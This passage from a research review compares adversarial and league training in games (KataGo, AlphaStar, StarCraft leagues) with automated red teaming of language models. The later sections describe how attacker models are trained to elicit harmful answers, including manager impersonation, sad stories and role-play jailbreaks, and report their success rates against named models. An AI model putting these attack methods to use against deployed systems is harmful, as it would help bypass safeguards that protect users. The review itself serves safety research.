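| Population, random differences | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| Population, selected for variety | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
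| Lee and colleagues' attack | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

In every column of the results, teams trained against a population of adversaries with random differences did better than teams trained against one adversary, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Selecting the population for variety added 6 points against a varied population, the kind of attack those teams had trained on, but less than 1 point against Lee and colleagues' attack. Training with purely random disturbances prepared a team for that attack slightly better than training against either population.

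Teams trained on Lee and colleagues' attack did best in every column, including those for other people's attacks. One well-designed attack can therefore prepare a team better than a varied group of simpler ones. However, Lee and colleagues had the advantage of testing their own method. Their attack also hits several units in succession, while the others hit one at a time, so the comparison tests the quality of attacks more than the number of attackers.

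Their attack also needed some randomness. When they always attacked the most damaging unit first instead of a random one, the trained teams became less robust. This is evidence that a single attacker can supply some of the variety that a population is supposed to provide, but it doesn't settle Vinitsky and colleagues' question, because the choice of first target is only one part of the attack.

A single search can also aim for variety directly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, 2023) describes a search for many different situations in which a program that plays simulated football makes poor decisions. The search exposed serious tactical weaknesses even though the program had trained for 45 days on a large computer system.

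### Do new attackers still win?

Swapping adversaries between runs is a fairly easy test because those adversaries never trained against the robot they meet. Czempin and Gleave (2022) used a harder test in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They trained a defender against a population of opponents, froze the defender, and then trained new attackers to beat it. The opponents in the population differed only in their random seeds, as in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment.

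In a game of laser tag, attackers needed more practice as the number of opponents the defender had trained against grew from 20 to 80. Beating a defender trained against 80 opponents took almost twice as many steps as beating one that had learned by playing against itself. In the other game, where one player tries to hide which of two landmarks is its target, training against two opponents worked as well as training against 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this game has only a handful of basic strategies, so a few opponents cover them all. The number of opponents a defender needs may depend more on how many strategies a game has than on how complicated it looks.

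Each opponent in this experiment trained for as long as the defender did, so a population of 80 used about 81 times as many training steps as the defender alone. This avoids the shortage of practice that may have limited Vinitsky and colleagues' larger populations, but it can't show that 80 opponents are a good use of a fixed budget. Czempin and Gleave argue that more self-play usually doesn't help once a program has stopped improving, so developers may as well spend spare computing power on opponents. Even so, attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained defenders on average.

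New attackers have also kept beating KataGo since its developer began training it against the ring-shaped trap. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained won 65% of its games against the strongest version from the end of 2023 with the same kind of trap. The developer then added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another adversary still won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. Wang and colleagues report that a member of their team learned to set one of these traps without a computer's help and beat several top Go programs.

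Replacing KataGo's type of neural network didn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a vision transformer instead, and an adversary still beat it in 78% of games. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against itself rarely explores positions that neither side would play.

One adversary did find a different kind of failure. It started from an early copy of the original adversary, saved before the original learned the ring-shaped trap. It won 91% of its games against the version of KataGo from the end of 2023 by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. A second adversary started from the same early copy but trained against a different defender, and it learned another ring-shaped trap, so starting from an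 early copy doesn't guarantee a new kind of failure.

None of these experiments tested a population of adversaries in Go. Even in the nine rounds of attack and defence, the defender met one new adversary at a time, and each adversary started from the one before it. All nine ended up using ring-shaped traps, so the defender saw many versions of one idea. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle is computing power. Finding the attacks in those nine rounds took 18 times as much of it as learning to resist them, so they call for more efficient ways of finding varied attacks. They also suggest replacing the usual self-play with a method such as policy-space response oracles, which might discover traps like these on its own and remove the weakness through training.

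## What do exploiter agents add in league training?

Vinitsky and colleagues gave every adversary in a population the same job of making the robot fail. League training gives agents different jobs. A league is a growing pool of game-playing agents and their saved earlier versions, which train against one another. Some agents try to play well against everyone, while others, called exploiters, train to beat particular opponents and so expose their weaknesses.

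The best-known training league produced AlphaStar, a program that plays the war game StarCraft II (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). In the game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight, and each sees only the areas near their own units and buildings. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the highest league for human players, and outranked 99.8% of rated players.

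### Why self-play can go in circles

The simplest way to train such an agent is self-play, in which it practises against its latest version. But the agent can go in circles, like the robot that kept switching between leaning north and leaning south. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) attributes this to forgetting, because an agent that learns to beat its latest version may forget how to beat an older one. StarCraft's armies can form such circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Immortals beat Stalkers, Stalkers beat Void Rays, and Void Rays beat Immortals, which can't shoot at flying units.

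Vinyals and colleagues measured this forgetting. They rated agents by Elo, a score calculated from game results. An agent trained only by self-play reached 1519, and one that played half its games against saved earlier versions reached 1540, so they looked about equally strong. But against the earlier version that beat it most often, the first agent won only 46% of games on average, while the second won 71%.

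Choosing among the saved versions at random wastes many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats. AlphaStar's league therefore favours hard opponents. If x is agent A's chance of beating opponent B, then:

chance of playing B = (1 − x)ᵖ ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all opponents

The exponent p controls how strongly the league favours hard opponents. If p is 2 and the agent beats three saved opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it will meet them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. It will never meet an opponent that it always beats. The weighting matters for exploiters because an agent that met hundreds of saved players equally often would hardly be affected by one player's successful trick. Without any self-play, weighted selection led to an Elo of 1273 and equal selection to 1143.

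### Three jobs in one league

All the agents in AlphaStar's league start from networks that imitate human players. The league trains 12 agents at once: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the game's three races, which have different units and buildings. From time to time, each agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the pool.

| Agent | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | Reset to the imitation network |
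|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all saved players (50%), and past main exploiters or old versions it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some practice against their earlier versions if it rarely wins | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
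| League exploiter | All saved players, with more games against the hard ones | When it beats every player in the pool in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

Suppose a main exploiter discovers an early attack that the main agent can't stop. A frozen copy of the exploiter joins the pool, and the main agent keeps playing against it until it learns to defend. Meanwhile, the exploiter restarts from the imitation network. Once the main agent can stop the old attack, the exploiter has to find another. A league exploiter looks for strategies that no agent in the pool can beat. Neither kind of exploiter has to be a good all-round player.

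At the online shop, a main exploiter would be a tester who attacks only the current version of the customer-service agent, then hands over to someone who hasn't seen her notes. A league exploiter would look for tricks that work on every version so far. Neither would be assigned a type of attack, such as refund requests or messages in Polish, because AlphaStar's exploiters specialise by opponent.

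Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million circles of three players that included an exploiter and in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 circles contained only main agents. The main agents mostly improved steadily, while the exploiters found strategies that beat some opponents and lost to others.

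### The 2019 comparison

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters' contribution in a smaller experiment, with one race, one map and at most 10 billion training steps.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares two whole leagues. Imagine that each league picks one agent to play each game, and chooses its mixture of agents so that the other league can exploit it as little as possible. The measure is the first league's expected win rate when both use their best mixtures:

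RPP = the sum over all pairs of pᵢ × qⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

Here league A picks agent i with probability pᵢ, league B picks agent j with probability qⱼ, and i beats j with probability Mᵢⱼ. For example, suppose league A has agents A1 and A2, and league B has B1 and B2.

| League A's choice | Win rate against B1 | Win rate against B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90% | 50% |
| A2 | 30% | 90% |
| A1 in 60% of games, A2 in 40% | 66% | 66% |

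League A can guarantee 66% with this mixture, and league B can hold it to 66% by playing B1 in 40% of games, so A's relative population performance is 66%. Adding ten copies of A1 to league A, or an agent that always loses, would leave it at 66%. A league therefore can't raise its score by adding duplicates, as it might if the measure were a simple average of win rates. But adding a new strategy also leaves the score unchanged if it doesn't improve the league's best mixture, however different that strategy is.

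Both measures rose substantially each time Vinyals and colleagues added a type of exploiter. The full league's main agents led main agents trained without exploiters by 284 Elo points, which on the paper's scale means winning roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of games against them. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the exploiters' specialized roles.

The complete league may have used more computing power than the main agent alone, because Vinyals and colleagues don't say whether the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each agent or to the whole league. In the full-size league, every agent had its own 32 chips and its own games. If the smaller experiment worked the same way, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, the complete league used four times as much computing power as the main agent alone. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement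 Learning* (2024) also notes that using three types of agent greatly increases the computing power needed for training. If the agents instead shared the 10 billion steps, the main agent improved despite getting less practice, and the case for exploiters is much stronger.

The experiment also didn't test a league with the same number of extra agents but no special jobs. Three more main agents might have provided some of the same benefit. The 57 test agents used to calculate Elo included 20 league exploiters from the full-size league. Only the third arrangement had trained against that type of opponent, which probably gave it an advantage.

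### Why the exploiters stopped winning

Late in AlphaStar's training, the main exploiters won less often. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The main agents also improved against 17 strategies they hadn't met in training, which supports that view.

But an exploiter can also lose because it isn't skilled enough to find its opponent's remaining weaknesses. In AlphaStar, a main exploiter started from the imitation network and had about a day to learn to beat an opponent that had been training for weeks. The gap it had to close in that day grew as training went on. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) saw the same decline in exploiters in their own copy of the league. They suggest that searching the whole space of strategies freely becomes too hard once the main agent is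 strong.

Huang and colleagues looked through AlphaStar's published games and found that human Grandmasters had easily beaten it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun towers beside the opponent's base early in the game. A cannon rush was also among the 17 test strategies, so doing better against a computer's version of an attack evidently didn't guarantee a good defence against a person's.

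### Six ways to start

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) ran into these problems sooner in *TStarBot-X* because they had far less computing power. Their league processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed and played only one race, the Zerg. When they copied AlphaStar's three agent roles, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days, in several repetitions. The exploiters also used few types of unit. Giving each exploiter as many training steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent.

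Han and colleagues responded by giving some exploiters a speciality. They trained their imitation network further on six sets of human games, each built around one unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an immediate attack by the workers that normally gather resources. Six exploiters each started from one of the resulting networks, and training encouraged them to stay close to it.

They also let an exploiter that had finished a round continue from an earlier exploiter that was beating the main agent in 20–50% of games, instead of returning to its starting network. Exploiters could then develop a promising attack over many rounds, and they stayed competitive with the main agent in the 57-day main training run. This suggests that AlphaStar's exploiters fell behind partly because they started over, although the two leagues had different main agents.

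Han and colleagues compared the new league with their copy of AlphaStar's by training each for a week on the same number of GPUs.

| | Copy of AlphaStar's league | League with specialities |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 1, with 32 chips | 1, with 32 chips |
| Exploiters | 4, with 16 chips each | 8, with 8 chips each |
| Exploiters with an assigned strategy | 0 | 6 |
| Start of a new round | The imitation network | A promising earlier exploiter, if there is one |

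The league with specialities had only slightly higher relative population performance, but its main agents were clearly better. Its exploiters also used a much wider range of units and buildings. Han and colleagues think that the exploiters' smaller share of chips held each of them back, while their variety made the main agents more robust. A group of attackers can therefore help train a defender even when its members are not much stronger than the ones they replace.

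This comparison used matched budgets, which the 2019 experiment may not have done. But the new league also had twice as many exploiters and different resets, so the comparison doesn't show how much the six strategies contributed. The final program's good results against people, which included 11 wins in 12 games against Grandmasters, don't show this either, because by then Han and colleagues had added hand-written rules and changed the learning algorithm. The algorithm change improved relative population performance much more visibly than the rules did.

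Strong exploiters can also teach the main agent bad habits. In an earlier training run, Han and colleagues noticed that their main agent had started building anti-aircraft defences whenever its opponent walled off its base, even if it had seen no aircraft. One exploiter in the league often built a wall and then attacked from the air, and the main agent had learned to treat every wall as the start of that attack. In the same version of the paper, they doubted that league exploiters were worth having, and guessed that the main agent would do about as well with extra practice against its own saved versions. They didn't test this, and they brought league exploiters back in the later league.

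### Free, random or chosen strategies

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing assigned specialities on their own. They trained several leagues for five days each with the same computing power, on one map and with one race, the Protoss. Every league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The leagues differed in what the exploiters tried to do:

- In the copy of AlphaStar's league, exploiters were free to use any strategy.
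- In the second league, each exploiter drew a random strategy from a list of 193 at 80% of resets, and was free after the rest.
- In the third, a program chose the strategies, and exploiters were free after only 20% of resets.

The list came from about 121,000 human games, which Huang and colleagues grouped by the order in which players constructed buildings and units. An exploiter with an assigned strategy kept it until its next reset and earned extra reward for following it.

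The program in the third league chose strategies for exploiters in two ways. After 30% of resets, it gave the exploiter one of the strategies with which the main agent won most often. The exploiter started as a copy of the current main agent and practiced to perfect that strategy. After 50% of resets, the exploiter started from the imitation network, and the program gave it a strategy that the main agent played badly so that it would explore neglected parts of the game.

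Huang and colleagues then had the main agents from all the leagues play one another, with 100 games per pair. The table shows each agent's lowest win rate against any rival. Two of the leagues also used opponent modelling, which predicts the opponent's hidden army and rewards the agent for scouting.

| Exploiters | Opponent modelling | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No | 6% |
| Random strategies | No | 12% |
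| Chosen strategies | No | 21% |
| Free | Yes | 19% |
| Chosen strategies | Yes | 50% |

Without opponent modelling, chosen strategies raised the lowest win rate from 6% to 21%. This is the best evidence from these leagues that telling attackers where to look can help, because the number of exploiters and the computing power stayed the same. With only 100 games per pair, the smaller steps from 6% to 12% and from 12% to 21% could each be due to chance. The Elo ratings, which draw on many more games, are also higher for chosen strategies than for random ones. But Huang and colleagues appear to have trained each league only once, and a second run might have turned out differently.

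The advantage of chosen strategies over random ones may also come partly from other differences between the leagues. Some exploiters in the third league started from the main agent, while none in the second did. The third league also had a better way of teaching unfamiliar strategies. Under the old reward, an exploiter could earn points for building the common units in its assigned strategy while skipping the crucial ones. The new reward counted only the units and buildings it produced in the right order, up to its first mistake, and another training signal pushed it towards the item it had missed.

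Huang and colleagues tested the old reward and the new method on six strategies that the main agent rarely carried out correctly. Under the old reward, exploiters never completed any of the six build orders. With the new method, they produced the last item in 50–80% of the games in which they had got everything before it right. Exploiters in the second league used the old reward, so some of them probably never played the strategy they drew. Similarly, if the shop assigned Polish conversations to a tester who didn't speak Polish, her failure to find anything would be no evidence against assigning testers to languages.

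Opponent modelling alone raised the lowest win rate by 13 points and chosen strategies alone raised it by 15, but together they raised it by 44. They may reinforce each other, since an agent can learn more from varied attacks if it can see which one is coming. But the main agent from the last row was one of the rivals, and probably the strongest. The other agents' lowest win rates may be their results against it, and so reflect overall strength more than a particular weakness. Training new attackers separately against each main agent would have been a fairer test.

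Huang and colleagues had three highly ranked professionals look for weaknesses in their final agent, which had trained for 50 days. Each played it 20 times, with breaks to study recordings of earlier games. The agent won most of the early games, but its win rate fell as the players learned more about it and tried other strategies. It finished with 32 wins in 60 games. None of the three found a strategy that beat it every time, though they evidently found weaknesses that remained after its training against exploiters.

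### How many weaknesses does a win rate reveal?

Huang and colleagues also ran their full system and their copy of AlphaStar's league for ten days each. Against all the players from both leagues, the full system's main agent won 84.1% of games on average and the copy's won 70.2%. Their lowest win rates were much further apart, at 44% and 1%. Neither the average nor the lowest win rate measures how many different weaknesses an agent has. The following made-up agents, which each face ten opposing strategies, illustrate this.

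| Agent | Results | Average win rate | Lowest win rate | Strategies that usually beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gap | Always beats nine, never beats the tenth | 90% | 0% | 1 |
| Steady | Beats each in 90% of games | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Five gaps | Always beats five, never beats the others | 50% | 0% | 5 |

The first two agents have the same average, and the first and third have the same lowest win rate. Only the results for each strategy distinguish all three. AlphaStar's 17 test strategies come closest to providing such results, because Vinyals and colleagues could count how many beat the main agents in more than half of 160 games. Like coverage, this count includes only the strategies that somebody put on the list.

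Even a count of winning strategies can overstate the number of weaknesses. Huang and colleagues tested two main agents, one with opponent modelling and one without, against four opponents that were each trained to use one strategy. The agent without opponent modelling won 22% of games against one opponent and about half against each of the others. The agent with it won 52% against the first opponent and did 6 to 10 percentage points better against the rest. All four strategies had apparently exploited the same weakness, that the agent paid too little attention to what its opponent was building. If failures were counted by what fixes them, the four strategies would share at least one.

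The number of exploiters in a league is weak evidence of how many different weaknesses they found. AlphaStar's pool held almost 900 players, but main agents added copies of themselves on a schedule, and exploiters added copies when they won or ran out of time. Two exploiters that each won 80% of games could also have used the same attack.

To measure variety more directly, Huang and colleagues had every exploiter from the ten-day leagues play 100 games against the same opponent and recorded what each exploiter built. They converted the distance d between each pair of records into a similarity, s = exp(−d/3), and calculated the determinant of the table of similarities. For two exploiters, the determinant is 1 − s², which is near 1 if they build very different things and 0 if they build the same things. The full system scored 0.229 and the copy of AlphaStar's league scored 0.002.

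The exploiters in the full system were more varied, but not necessarily a hundred times more. The score is a determinant, so it falls close to zero if any two exploiters are nearly identical, however different the others are. It also includes exploiters that lost, and two exploiters that build different armies may win for the same reason. The score measures how widely the exploiters searched. Counting distinct failures would still require working out why each attack succeeded.

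### Later leagues

Vinyals and colleagues hoped their methods would be useful for self-driving cars and personal assistants. The later papers discussed here still use leagues only in games, and several try to train exploiters more efficiently or choose opponents differently.

*Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes exploiters rewarded at every step for leaving the opponent in a position where even its best move has a low expected value. A standard exploiter may get no feedback on its attack until the game ends. The new exploiters learned faster in several small games and in a full league for the commercial fighting game For Honor. The method makes each attacker more efficient without dividing the work further, but it requires access to the opponent's own value estimates. A developer testing its own model might have comparable access, but a bounty hunter would not.

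Designers can also create specialists by hand. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against a league, its own earlier versions and a fixed set of flawed players that imitate common human mistakes. The league has a limited number of places, and a new agent replaces the lowest-rated member if it has a higher rating. That rule keeps opponents strong, but it could remove an exploiter that loses to almost every opponent and beats only the agent that most needs to train against it.

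Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, shows that practice against one group of opponents may not prepare agents for another. He used five recipes to train agents to play the card game Exploding Kittens. Agents that kept practising against fixed outside opponents did best against a random player, a rule-based program and two language models, but they ranked 17.7th out of 20 on average against the other trained agents.

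Variety didn't help before league play, when each of Ananda Kumar's agents learned by copying six teachers. Agents whose teachers were six versions of one algorithm ended up beating agents whose teachers were five different algorithms and a set of rules. One of the varied teachers had learned to prefer moves from games it had lost, and its weakness may have outweighed any benefit from variety.

The ranking also depended on how agents were scored. One agent came first out of 50 by games won but eighth by the number of opponents it beat. Among the top 20, 15% of all trios formed a circle in which each agent beat the next, compared with the 25% expected if every match-up were a coin toss. Because the game involves so much luck, some of these circles may come from evenly matched agents rather than real differences in strategy.

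League training has not made agents hard to exploit in general. *FightLadder* (2024), a set of fighting games for testing such methods, includes a league with the same three roles as AlphaStar's. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this kind of training in which researchers froze the highest-rated league agent and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The exploiter won about 94% of games. An agent that had never trained against another learning agent was even easier to beat, so the league had helped, but only a little against an attacker with a fixed target and plenty of time.

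## Should automated red teaming of language models use one attacker or several?

Programs that attack language models often get stuck on one or two strategies, much as Han and colleagues' StarCraft agent did. Tava measured this mode collapse. Researchers have tried to prevent it both by making one attacker vary its attacks and by training several attackers to search different areas.

### Why an attacker repeats itself

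An attacker that earns a reward for every success earns nothing extra for succeeding in different ways. Suppose it tries to get undeserved refunds from an online shop's agent and starts out using three approaches equally often. Posing as the manager works 90% of the time, a sad story 80% and a request in Polish 10%. The attacker gets the highest average reward by always posing as the manager, so it stops using the other two approaches, although the shop may need a separate fix for each.

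Trainers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the model the attacker started as. Wang, Xue and colleagues write the usual objective as:

average reward − λ × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best attacker under this objective uses each approach in proportion to p × e^(r/λ), where p is the starting model's rate of using the approach and r is the approach's average reward. The table applies this formula to the three refund approaches, except in the last row, where the attacker uses each approach in proportion to its success rate.

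| Training rule | Poses as manager | Sad story | Polish request | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.02) | 99% | 1% | 0% | 90% |
| Moderate penalty (λ = 0.1) | 73% | 27% | 0% | 87% |
| Strong penalty (λ = 1) | 42% | 38% | 19% | 71% |
| In proportion to success | 50% | 44% | 6% | 81% |

A weak penalty hardly helps, while a strong one preserves all three approaches but makes the attacker use a fifth of its attempts on one that rarely works.

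The way attackers learn makes the narrowing hard to reverse. Many of them use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the attacker makes a group of attempts at the same goal. Each attempt gets a score:

score = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, the attacker poses as the manager five times and succeeds four times, and tells a sad story three times and succeeds once. Each success scores about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29, so the manager messages total +1.81 and the sad stories −1.81. The attacker will then tell fewer sad stories, even though one worked. Once it poses as the manager in all eight attempts and always succeeds, every score is zero, so the reward does nothing to bring the sad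 stories back.

A rising success rate can hide this loss. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) notes a similar pattern in models trained to solve problems with checkable answers. They do better than the models they started from when both get a few attempts at each problem, but worse when both get many. If the same is true of attackers, a trained one could succeed more often on its first attempt and still find fewer distinct failures in a long campaign.

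In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft used GRPO to train an attacker that could talk to its target for up to five turns. It got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 for 90% of the harmful goals in one test set and 91% in another, compared with about 60% for the attacker model before training. But when they trained attackers and a defender together, the attackers settled on a few ways of framing their requests.

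Two published remedies for repetitive attacks change how randomly the attacker chooses its next word. In tests, one made the attacks slightly more varied but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can choose its words quite freely and still tell the same kind of story every time.

The narrow attacks may also have left gaps in the defender's training. On one standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded against Microsoft's best defender 4.7% of the time, the same rate as for a defender trained by a rival method. Role-play jailbreaks from outside the training succeeded 24.0% of the time against Microsoft's defender and 10.3% against the rival. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the lack of variety in the attacks explains this weakness, but the two defenders' training also differed in other ways.

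### Three remedies for a single attacker

The most direct remedy is to pay the attacker for novelty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2024, in which an attack earns more if it differs from earlier ones. In simplified form:

reward = success + β × novelty

The weight β is hard to set. If it is too low, the attacker repeats itself, and if it is too high, the attacker can get more reward for strange messages that fail than for familiar ones that work. According to Wang, Xue and colleagues, rewarding variety in this way has lowered methods' success rates.

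Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that rewarding attackers for variety can have unpredictable results. Some of their attackers became more varied and more successful at eliciting kinds of failure they hadn't trained on. In other runs, training collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

An attacker can also earn a novelty bonus for new wording without finding a new idea. *CoFiBreak* (2026) therefore rewards strategies that are rare within a GRPO group. In the refund example, the one successful sad story would earn a larger bonus than any of the four successful manager messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommended this kind of reward after their word-level remedies failed.

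Another remedy changes the attacker's training objective. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to its reward, as in the last row of the refund table. Lee, Kim and colleagues applied this to red teaming. Their attacker still produces more effective attacks more often, but training doesn't push it to abandon those that work slightly less well.

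However, a GFlowNet spreads its attempts over different texts, and many texts can exploit the same weakness. If the attacker can produce 99 wordings of the manager message and one sad story, and all 100 work equally well, it will produce the sad story only once in 100 attempts. Lee, Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving near-copies out of the store of past attacks that the attacker learns from. Wang, Xue and colleagues object that a suitable similarity cutoff is hard to choose.

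*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with a small attacker and a somewhat larger target. When the attacker had trained only on examples, 8% of its attacks worked. After GFlowNet training and a final stage of imitating its own best attacks, 79% worked. The average similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so variety rose along with success. But the similarity figure includes failed attacks, and the experiment did not compare this attacker with one trained only to succeed.

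Ozcam and colleagues also trained attackers in English and Turkish, then tried their attacks on a larger version of the target. The English attacks kept their high success rate, while the Turkish ones, which had worked better on the original target, lost much of theirs. They think the Turkish attacks transferred badly because they were more similar to one another. This is plausible, but the difference in language could also explain the result.

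Rainbow Teaming, by Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, keeps an archive with one slot for each type of failure. It repeatedly takes an attack from the archive, has a language model rewrite it, and keeps the new version if it beats the attack already in its slot. Attacks compete only within a slot, so an excellent refund attack can't displace a mediocre privacy attack. But the model that rewrites the attacks doesn't learn from the results. A later version, Ruby Teaming, adds a memory of earlier successes.

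### Four attackers and 154 types of failure

Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, the method developed by Wang, Xue and colleagues, combines an archive, in the form of its 14-by-11 grid of harms and attack styles, with several trained attackers. By default it uses four attackers, each built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They first learn from example attacks, and then train by reinforcement learning for 5,000 steps. A round of this training works roughly as follows:

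1. The program chooses a cell from those assigned to one of the attackers, such as fraud by role play, and names it in the attacker's instructions.
2. The attacker writes a prompt, and the target model answers it.
3. One judge model estimates how likely the answer is to be unsafe and which type of harm it contains. Another identifies the style of the prompt.
4. The attacker's reward depends on how unsafe the answer is and on how confidently the judges place the attack in the assigned cell.
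5. The program stores the prompt under the cell where the judges placed it, even if that isn't the assigned one. If the cell's store is full, the prompt replaces the lowest-scoring one there, provided that it scores higher.

The attackers also practise on stored prompts from their assigned cells, and the program draws the highest-scoring prompts most often.

The attackers specialise by style. Each one has two or three of the 11 styles and covers all 14 harms with them. At the shop, one tester would pose as people in authority and another would tell emotional stories, and both would try to get refunds and private data. Confining the fraud investigator to refunds would instead be specialising by harm.

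The first assignment is random. Every 400 steps, the program checks how often each attacker writes in each style and reassigns the styles. The attackers take turns, and each gets the unclaimed style it writes in most often. The table shows how this would work with two attackers and four styles.

| Attacker | Slang | Role play | False authority | Misspellings | Styles it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
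| First | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | Slang, false authority |
| Second | 40% | 45% | 10% | 5% | Role play, misspellings |

The second attacker rarely misspells words, but it has to take misspelling as its style because no other attacker has it. This stops the group from abandoning an unpopular style, as a single attacker easily might. But the program counts how often an attacker uses a style rather than how well its attacks work, so an attacker can keep a style in which it mostly fails.

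Wang, Xue and colleagues compared the method with several others on the same grid, giving each the same number of training steps and evaluations. The table shows coverage (the share of cells with at least one attack) and QD-Score (the sum of the best scores in the filled cells).

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B coverage | Llama-3.1-8B QD-Score | Gemma-2-9B coverage | Gemma-2-9B QD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
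| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 66% | 53.2 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 45.5 | 82% | 74.8 |
| One attacker, rewarded for success | 58% | 64.2 | 58% | 63.9 |
| One attacker, GFlowNet | 74% | 80.2 | 75% | 77.0 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 102.2 | 98% | 93.9 |

On Llama, nearly all of the new method's lead comes from filling more cells of the grid. Its average score in the cells it filled was about 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the GFlowNet attacker and 0.72 for the attacker rewarded only for success. The success-only attacker was good at the attacks it used but left 42% of the grid empty.

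Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming were at a disadvantage because they started from a raw set of weak prompts, while the trained attackers learned from a set that another attack program had already improved. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence against archives, especially since the winning method also uses one.

Some of the published examples raise doubts about the scores. One garbled prompt about a rumour in a small town drew a reply that began by praising the start of a story and offering suggestions, yet the judge scored the reply 0.905 out of 1 for being unsafe. Wang, Xue and colleagues print only the beginning of the reply, so the rest may be worse, but a person should check a sample of such attacks before anyone counts them as failures.

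### What the extra attackers contribute

The full method differs from the single GFlowNet attacker in several ways, so Wang, Xue and colleagues also tested simpler versions on smaller target models.

| Version | Number of attackers | Store divided by cell | Assigned cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | One | No | No |
| Plain group | Several | No | No |
| Group with divided store | Several | Yes | No |
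| Random assignment | Several | Yes | Yes, chosen at random |
| Full method | Several | Yes | Yes, with regular reassignment |

The plain group of attackers beat the single GFlowNet attacker on both coverage and QD-Score, and dividing the store by cell raised both further. The two versions with assigned cells did better still, and the full method did best.

Comparing one attacker with a plain group comes closest to isolating the effect of the number of attackers, because all of them had the same goal and the same kind of training. In Tava's experiment, attackers whose training differed only by chance ended up with quite different mixes of strategies. Pooling attackers that have narrowed in different ways gives a broader collection than any one of them would. But each attacker has its own trainable parameters, so a group can also store more than one attacker can, and a single larger attacker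 might have done as well.

The later steps don't isolate the effect of dividing the labour, because a single attacker could also use a divided store, receive instructions naming a cell and earn a reward for hitting it. Wang, Xue and colleagues don't report testing that combination, so we can't tell from their results whether four attackers are better than one with the same guidance.

On Gemma-2-9B, groups of two, four and eight attackers covered 96%, 98% and 98% of the grid, with QD-Scores of 91.3, 93.9 and 99.6. Two attackers nearly filled the grid, which left little room to measure the benefit of adding more. The rise in QD-Score from two attackers to four is also smaller than the effect of changing how often four attackers swap styles. Their score fell from 93.9 to 87.3 when they swapped every 200 steps, and to 89.1 when they swapped every 800.

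The need for several attackers may also depend on how capable each one is. GPT-2 might struggle to learn 11 styles at once, which a much larger model might do easily. A direct test would train one attacker on all 154 cells with the complete method, give it the same total steps and trainable parameters as the group of four, and score both on a held-out grid.

Several attackers can be faster to train than one. Training the group took about 48 hours, compared with about 112 hours for each single attacker trained by reinforcement learning, because the group's members could train in parallel. A developer with a release deadline might prefer the group even if it found no more failures.

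### GPT-Red, one attacker with many opponents

OpenAI designed GPT-Red to produce attacks varied enough that the company could train defenders against it without "requiring many different specialized attacker models". GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and learned through self-play against a group of defending models.

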